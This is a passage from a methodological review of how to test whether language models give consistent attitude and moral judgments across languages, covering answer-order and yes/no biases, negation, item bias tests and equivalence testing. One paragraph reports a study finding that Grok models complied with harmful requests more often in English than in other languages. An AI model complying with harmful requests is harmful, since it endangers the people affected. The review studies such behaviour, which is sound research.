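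The differences between languages are hard to interpret because German and Polish had one task each, and neither was among the seven English tasks. Braun also used only one prompt for each condition. Still, the positive values show that the preference for "no" in moral questions need not carry over to other kinds of question.

### Word, position and verdict

A model's "yes" can reflect agreement, a bias toward the word or a bias toward the position where it appears. Huang, who also led the six-language study, separated these effects in English in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). The experiment asked ten models about 20 moral dilemmas in more than 1.35 million trials, switching between "approve" and "oppose" and reversing the order of "yes" and "no".

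Huang's measure is q_p − q_np, which is twice b. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, it was −0.91 when "yes" came first and about −0.49 when "no" came first. The effect of the word is the average of the two, and the effect of position is half the difference:

word: (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position: (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

The model answered "yes" about 5 percent of the time when "yes" was listed first and about 26 percent when it was listed second. It had a strong bias towards "no" and a weaker one towards whichever option came last.

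GPT-5.6 Luna's bias score on this test was −0.08, close to zero. When the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed, with an effect size of 0.42. A yes/no question can hide this tendency because "yes" is always the affirmative answer, so a bias against the word can cancel out a bias toward affirming.

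These habits had the most influence on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a curve:

P(endorse) = 1 / (1 + e^−((stance ± pull) / width))

The stance runs from −1 to 1, the pull is the strength of the habit, and a small width means the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other. The sign of the pull depends on the wording. With a pull of 0.2 and a width of 0.3, a model with a stance of 0 endorses the action 34 percent of the time under one wording and 66 percent under the other. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 88 and 97 percent.

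A single habit can therefore shift some items by 32 points and others by 9. If the habit is stronger in Spanish than in English, the contested items will seem to have DIF even when their translations are perfect.

Letting models reason before answering reduced the largest effects of word and position but didn't remove every bias. Removing the answer options worked better. When models described their decisions in their own words and another model classified them, the classified decisions correlated with the original models' ratings of the same dilemmas at a median of 0.87.

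### What "yes" means after a negative question

An English speaker who thinks an act was acceptable usually answers the question "Wasn't it wrong?" with "No, it wasn't", where "no" matches the negative sentence that follows. Linguists call this a polarity-based system. In a truth-based system, the speaker says the equivalent of "Yes, it wasn't", where "yes" confirms the negative statement in the question. *On truth and polarity in negation processing* (Vanek and Zhang, 2023) cites a survey that found 44 languages with a truth-based system, including Japanese, and 49 without one, including Spanish. German and French also have words, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative.

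Speakers don't follow these systems strictly. In *Is Mandarin Chinese a Truth-Based Language?*, Li, González-Fuente and colleagues (2016) asked eight Mandarin speakers to contradict negative statements and questions. In a truth-based system, the expected answer is "no" followed by a positive sentence, but only 52 percent of the answers contained a word for "no". The rest just stated the correction.

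Huang and colleagues had models start with "yes" or "no" and continue the sentence. They scored the first word by the polarity-based rule and compared the result with the meaning of the whole sentence. For each model in each language, the scores for all the stories form a judgment profile, and the researchers calculated how strongly pairs of profiles correlated:

| Profiles compared | Median correlation | Average difference per story |
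|---|---|---|
| Plain question: first word and its own sentence | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Negative question: first word and its own sentence | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Negative question: these sentences and free sentences | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The first word contradicted the sentence it came with in 31 percent of replies to negative questions, compared with 3 percent of replies to plain questions. Random variation between runs can't explain the low correlation of 0.67, because the first word and the sentence come from the same reply. The sentences nearly match those the models wrote freely, so requiring a "yes" or "no" hardly changed the judgment. The error comes from assuming that "yes" always affirms the term in the question.

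This finding depends on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, reading the sentences correctly. Native readers agreed with it on 95.5 percent of 400 replies in four languages. Three other judge configurations agreed with its reading in 93 to 96 percent of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of the rare conflicts after plain questions. Some of the 3 percent are therefore probably Claude Sonnet 5's mistakes.

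A researcher can't correct the scores with one rule per language. The table shows how often the models' answers followed the polarity-based system. The English questions are examples of each type:

| | English | French | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 80% | 77% |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% | 91% | 58% | 21% | – | 41% |
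| "Do you not oppose it?" | 22% | 78% | 59% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

English is supposed to be polarity-based, but the models mostly gave truth-based answers to "Do you not oppose it?" Models also differed from one another. For one Japanese question, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen favoured the polarity-based answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral favoured the truth-based one.

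### Recognising a model in another language

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model's judgments are distinctive enough to identify it in another language. Within each language, they subtracted the models' average score for each story from each model's own score, leaving only the differences between models. This gave each of the eight models a profile in each of six languages, and they compared each of these 48 profiles with the other 47. When the models answered with a letter, the most similar profile belonged to the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases. When they answered in free sentences, this happened in only 15 cases, and chance would produce about five.

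The researchers suggest that free sentences give coarser scores than letters. With free sentences, 81 percent of story scores were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49 percent for letters, so small differences between models disappear. Averaging over two option orders explains part of the gap, but with one order and one reply per question, still only 57 percent of letter scores were 0 or 1. The researchers say their comparison doesn't establish that coarser scoring is the cause.

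The letter profiles may also reflect answering habits. If a model always picks the second option when it is unsure, averaging over both orders gives it a score of 0.5 on every such story, in every language. That score favours neither judgment, but the pattern of 0.5s could still help identify the model.

A model's story scores differed between languages by an average of 0.07 when it answered in free sentences and 0.10 when it answered with letters. Different models answering in the same language differed by 0.09 and 0.15, respectively. Free sentences therefore made each model look more consistent across languages, but they also made the models more alike and so harder to tell apart. This is why the lower count of correct matches for free sentences doesn't mean that the judgments are less consistent. The score differences are more relevant than the number of correct matches to whether a model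 judges the same way in two languages.

These figures partly reflect chance variation and any errors in the translated stories. They leave out replies that took both sides or no position, which made up about 15 percent of the free sentences. A model that hedged more in Japanese than in English could therefore still look consistent. No native speaker reviewed the Korean and French material, and no human study covers the same stories in all six languages. The researchers caution that recognising a model across languages isn't evidence of an internal state independent of language.

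### Which published differences could be answering habits

Studies that used a single wording or counted "yes" as agreement are the most likely to have mistaken a model's way of answering for its judgment. Weeber and colleagues' political study is less likely to have this problem because it reversed both the statements and the order of the answers. Labat and colleagues tested every order of the answer options, so a preference for one position is unlikely to explain the differences they found on particular questions. But they didn't use opposite wordings, so a tendency to agree could still play a part.

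A preference for the midpoint is harder to rule out, because reversed statements don't reveal it. It may still explain GPT-3.5's French scores on the Political Compass and GPT-4o's Chinese scores on the stigma scales.

A habit of answering closer to the midpoint in Chinese may also have affected the results of *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, which compared nine models in Chinese and English on seven questionnaires. Eight of the traits that shifted between languages had average scores clearly above or below the midpoint, and six of these moved towards the midpoint in Chinese. Fairness, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness fell, while purity and dominance rose. The other two, moral disengagement and acceptance of harm for a greater good, moved further below the midpoint, so this habit can't explain every shift.

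The models in that study also gave no usable answer to 17.2 percent of the items in English and 9.5 percent in Chinese. Averages of the remaining answers can therefore cover different items in each language. If a model skips the statements about feelings in English but rates them in Chinese, its score can differ between the languages even if its other answers are the same.

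## A test procedure, step by step

No study has yet combined opposed wordings, several translations, tests of single items and a test for measurement invariance. The nine steps below are a proposal for doing so with an English and a Spanish questionnaire, based on what has worked and failed in studies of people and language models.

1. State the claim, the models it covers and the largest gap that would still count as no real difference.
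2. Write each item in two opposed wordings.
3. Prepare several versions in each language, and have bilingual people check them.
4. Combine every version with every answer format and order of options.
5. Run each combination more than once, each time in a new conversation.
6. Check the answers for refusals and misunderstandings.
7. Split the variation in the answers into its sources.
8. Test each item for DIF, using anchor items chosen beforehand.
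9. Compare scores only as far as the invariance results allow, and test whether the gap is small enough to ignore.

### The claim

The claim that a model believes the same thing in English and Spanish is too vague to test. It could mean that one model gives 20 particular statements the same average rating in both languages, that it would do so for any similar statements, or that language models in general do. The broader the claim, the more sources of error the researcher has to count. *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for tests of skill, separating accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure has a larger margin of error because the benchmark is only a sample of that population.

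The researcher also needs to record the exact model version and its settings. A provider can change the model behind an unchanged name, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues saved the identifier returned with every answer. Collecting the English and Spanish answers over the same days and in random order is safest, because otherwise an update could look like an effect of language.

### Items and their versions

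Ten items per attitude is a sensible minimum, since some will probably have DIF. Each item also needs an opposite, such as "The state should leave income differences as they are". Subtracting the opposite's rating from 6 makes a high number mean support for redistribution in both wordings.

The choice of evaluative terms also affects the scores. Huang and colleagues asked about each story with several pairs of terms, such as "wrong" and "right" or "oppose" and "support". When they changed the pair but kept the model and language the same, the story scores correlated at a median of 0.82, compared with 0.72 when they changed the model instead. Researchers who use a single pair can therefore mistake an effect of those terms for a judgment.

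Huang and colleagues translated each story with two commercial services and two language models, and used two of the four versions in the experiment. An automatic screen flagged 184 translations, and the researchers read these and removed 71. A study of attitudes should add at least one version that a person translated from scratch.

The test needs as many English paraphrases as Spanish translations, because an odd English wording would otherwise affect every comparison. Reviewers should check for changes in meaning before anyone sees the model's answers, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did with the Political Compass, because reviewers who already know which items differ between languages will tend to find fault with the translations of those items.

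### Collecting the answers

Both languages should get the same mix of formats, such as a rating from 1 to 5 and a free-form sentence that another model classifies, with the options in both orders. Some format changes may alter what the question measures. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the example of switching from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning, and recommends treating this as a separate part of the design. Averaging the two kinds of answer could hide a gap between the languages that appears in only one kind.

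Models should answer with the random sampling that they use in practice. Greedy decoding takes less compute, but it always picks the most likely next word and so gives one fixed answer, which can be untypical. Libovický compared the two methods when models reasoned before answering. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between Mistral's answers and the American averages was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding.

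Missing answers can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the model gives no usable answer in 10 percent of the Spanish runs and averages 3.0 in the rest. The full average would be 2.8 if the missing answers were all 1s and 3.2 if they were all 5s. The researcher should report how often the model refuses in each language, and compare averages only for items that it answers in both languages.

A model can also answer a question that it has misunderstood. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok models, which complied with harmful requests more often in English than in languages with less training text. The models may have seemed more cautious in those languages only because they misunderstood the requests. But another model classified only 2.2 percent of the replies as misunderstandings, and English was still the least safe language after correcting for them. For an attitude item,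 the check could be a question with a correct answer, such as "Would someone who wants higher taxes on the rich agree with this statement?" If the model gets it wrong only in Spanish, its Spanish rating is poor evidence of a different opinion.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

A mixed model is a regression that estimates average effects, such as the gap between two languages, together with the spread of effects across things that the researcher has sampled, such as items and translations. For one language model, it could be:

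rating = average + item + language + item × language + version + item × version + format + language × format + run

A version is one translation or paraphrase of the whole questionnaire, and each belongs to one language.

| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Item | Does the model agree with some statements more than others in both languages? |
| Language | How large is the average gap between the languages? |
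| Item × language | Is the gap larger for some items than for others? |
| Version | Does one translator's style raise or lower all the ratings? |
| Item × version | How much does the wording of a single item matter? |
| Format | Does the way of answering change the ratings in both languages? |
| Language × format | Does the gap depend on the way of answering? |
| Run | How much do answers vary when nothing else changes? |

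If the test includes statements with opposite wordings, the analysis needs a term for wording and another for language × wording. Suppose the model picks numbers that are 0.4 lower in Spanish regardless of the statement. Once the ratings of the opposites are reversed, the Spanish ratings are 0.4 lower for the ordinary statements and 0.4 higher for their opposites. These shifts cancel, so the language term is zero and the language × wording term captures the model's tendency to pick lower numbers in Spanish.

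The language term still includes any bias that all the items, versions and formats share. To separate that bias from a change of attitude, the researcher needs evidence other than the model's answers, such as the answers of bilingual people who received one version or the other at random.

Splitting variance in this way comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The researcher first estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, then uses the estimates to predict the precision of other designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the method on simulated data in which three models rate 120 short texts five times with each of four prompts. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model and prompt was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once Kishore counted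 differences between models and prompts as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

Those numbers depend on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation. In real data, the main source of error varies by task. Messing found that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in average safety scores, and prompt wording for less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions within a subject category accounted for 72.2 percent. Neither author varied the language, so a researcher needs a pilot study to find out how much translations contribute.

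### Testing the items

For a single model, a differential item functioning (DIF) test compares an item's gap between languages with the average gap of the anchor items. The standard error has to include the variation between versions of an item, or one odd translation could look like DIF. With many models, the researcher can use the same DIF detection methods as test makers. In both cases, the researcher should list the anchors in the report, explain why they can be trusted, and show how the results change with a different set.

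Testing many items produces false alarms. If 20 items are all fair and the researcher tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance of flagging at least one is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so here the researcher flags an item only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This stricter threshold makes false alarms rare but misses many real shifts.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items at or below 5 percent. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The researcher then finds the largest p-value below its limit and flags that item and every item with a smaller p-value. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03. Their limits are 0.0025,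 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the method flags three items. Without a correction the researcher would flag five, and with Bonferroni only one. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard used this method in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*.

When there are enough respondents to fit a factor model, the level of invariance that holds limits what the researcher can compare. The usual chi-square tests take equal parameters as the null hypothesis, so a small study can pass because it has too little data to detect a difference. *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables* adds equivalence testing to the sequence of invariance tests, so that the researcher must show that the groups are comparable.

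### Showing that two languages agree

The same problem arises when comparing averages. If a gap isn't statistically significant, it may be zero, or the study may have been too imprecise to detect it. As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. A procedure can, however, show that a difference is too small to matter.

The primer *Equivalence Tests* describes the most common way to do this, two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses bounds, for example −0.2 and 0.2 points on the five-point scale. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap of −0.2 or lower, and the other whether they rule out a gap of 0.2 or higher. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, the researcher can treat the two languages as equivalent. An estimated gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.079 is 3.2 standard errors above the lower bound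 and 1.9 below the upper one. Both distances exceed the required 1.645.

According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a shortcut always gives the same decision as the two tests. The languages count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the bounds. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test leaves 5 percent in one tail.

| 90 percent interval for the gap | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion with bounds of ±0.2 |
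|---|---|---|
| −0.08 to 0.18 | No | Equivalent |
| −0.30 to 0.40 | No | Undecided |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Different, but too little to matter |
| 0.25 to 0.55 | Yes | Different by more than the bounds allow |

The intervals in the top two rows have the same midpoint, 0.05, and an ordinary significance test would give the same result for both. But only the narrower interval is evidence that the model answers similarly in both languages.

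The Political Compass results contain a similar pair, Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o, whose economic scores hardly changed between English and Spanish. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the statements, the 95 percent interval for the shift ran from −0.69 to 0.69 for Qwen-2.5 and from −1.4 to 1.6 for GPT-4o. With bounds of ±1, only Qwen-2.5 would pass. Even passing Qwen-2.5 would be premature, because the intervals reflect the choice of statements but not their wording, and its shift was outside these bounds with the reworded questionnaires.

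Differences on single items can cancel out in an average, so the researcher should also run equivalence tests on each item, with wider bounds because each item has fewer answers.

### Setting the bounds

The bounds determine what the test can show, and they can't be derived statistically. *baymedr*, a paper on software for such tests, leaves the choice to experts in the subject or to official guidelines. Medical experts can ask patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* mentions a 100-millimetre pain scale on which 9 millimetres is the point where people with back pain say they feel "slightly better".

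Without such a basis, researchers often use a standardised effect. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, used a tenth of a standard deviation because its authors found no comparable earlier results. This is a poor choice for a single language model because the bound then depends on how much the model's ratings vary from run to run. If their standard deviation is 0.7, the bound is 0.07 points, but if it is 0.1, the bound is 0.01. A gap of 0.05 would be within the first bound and outside the second, although it matters equally in both cases.

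Bounds in scale points are easier to justify. A gap of 0.2 means that about one answer in five moves by one step, for example from "agree" to "neither". The researcher could compare that with the differences between models. If several models range from 2.6 to 3.8 on the same items, a gap of 0.2 would rarely change which of them looks more favourable to redistribution. The gap between two English paraphrases is another reference point, but the same bounds should apply to every model so that an erratic model doesn't get wider bounds than a steady one. The researcher has to fix the bounds before seeing the answers, because knowing that the interval ends at 0.18 would make ±0.2 seem reasonable.

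### How many items, versions and runs

The variance terms show where extra effort pays off. The squared standard error of the language gap is roughly the sum of these parts:

- (spread of the gap across items)² / items
- 2 × (version spread)² / versions per language
- 2 × (item × version spread)² / (items × versions)
- (spread of the gap across formats)² / formats
- 2 × (run spread)² / answers per language

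Suppose a pilot study finds standard deviations of 0.3 for the gap across items, 0.1 for versions, 0.2 for the item × version interaction, 0.1 for the gap across formats and 0.7 for runs. Each design in the table uses 20 items and 2,560 answers per language, with the answers split evenly between the two opposed wordings.

| Versions per language | Formats | Runs of each combination | Standard error for these 20 items | Standard error for all similar items |
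|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 128 | 0.185 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.077 | 0.102 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.068 | 0.096 |

The column for these 20 items leaves out how much the gap varies across items, because a claim about a fixed questionnaire doesn't depend on which other items the researcher might have written. In that column, increasing the number of runs from 10 to 128 with one version and one format only lowers the standard error from 0.20 to 0.19.

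The test has an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within ±0.2, when the true gap is zero, only if the standard error is no more than 0.068. With eight versions and eight formats, the standard error is just small enough for conclusions about the fixed questionnaire. It is much too large for conclusions about all similar items, and even 60 items would only reduce it to 0.074. In the same design, the standard error of a single item's gap is about 0.15, which is too large for bounds of ±0.2 but small enough for ±0.5.

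These figures depend on invented spreads, but Messing found a similar pattern in real safety ratings. Using three prompts and three judges, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and gained only another 5 percent. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, standard errors that left out variation from prompts and judges were 53 to 70 percent too small. Adding items made this worse, because the interval narrowed around an estimate that still contained the error from the prompt.

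Variance estimates from a small pilot can be very imprecise. Kishore estimated the variance between models at 0.077, but with only three models the 95 percent interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Two translations would be almost as weak a basis for conclusions about translation in general. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings of a prompt, which is a reasonable target for translations too.

### One model or many

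A researcher with only one language model can carry out most of the procedure, including the mixed model, the comparison of items with anchors and the equivalence tests. The result describes the language model's average answers to a set of items but does not show whether those items measure one attitude.

Answers that a model gives as a persona can't substitute for its own. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also gave the Political Compass to models playing five Argentine political identities, such as *peronista* and *libertario*. Qwen-2.5's answers shifted robustly between Spanish and English under two of the five identities, but not without an identity. Mistral Large's answers shifted robustly without an identity, but those shifts did not reappear when it played one.

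A claim about language models in general requires testing a sample of them. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.32 across models, which fits the earlier example of models whose ratings correlate at 0.8 between languages, about 22 independent models would give an 80 percent chance of showing that the average gap lies within ±0.2. Related models provide less information. If their gaps have an average correlation of 0.05, even a very large sample gives no more information than 20 independent models would. It may be more realistic to limit the claim to the models tested and name them.

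The number of languages also affects the chance of success. To claim that a model's results in nine other languages are all equivalent to its results in English, a researcher needs all nine tests to succeed, but doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. If each test has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and the tests are independent, all nine will succeed only 13 percent of the time, even for a perfectly consistent model. A researcher who instead claims equivalence only for the languages that passed does need a correction.

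### How existing studies compare

Huang and colleagues come closest to this procedure in how they collected answers, and Zhang and colleagues in how they tested items. None of the studies in the table seems to have included an equivalence test. This matters most for Weeber and colleagues, whose main finding is that languages did not differ significantly. Confidence intervals and bounds would show how large a difference their data can rule out. A dash in the table means that opposed wordings don't apply, because the items test skills or refusals.

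| Study | Several versions per language | Opposed wordings | Format or order varied | Repeated runs | DIF test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Yes | No | No | 4 | No |
| Weeber and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Order | 30 | No |
| Labat and colleagues | No | No | Order | No | No |
| Braun | No | Partly | Format | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Both | 3, for some prompts | No |
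| Zhang and colleagues | No | – | No | 10 | Yes |
| *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* | No | – | No | No | Yes, for difficulty |
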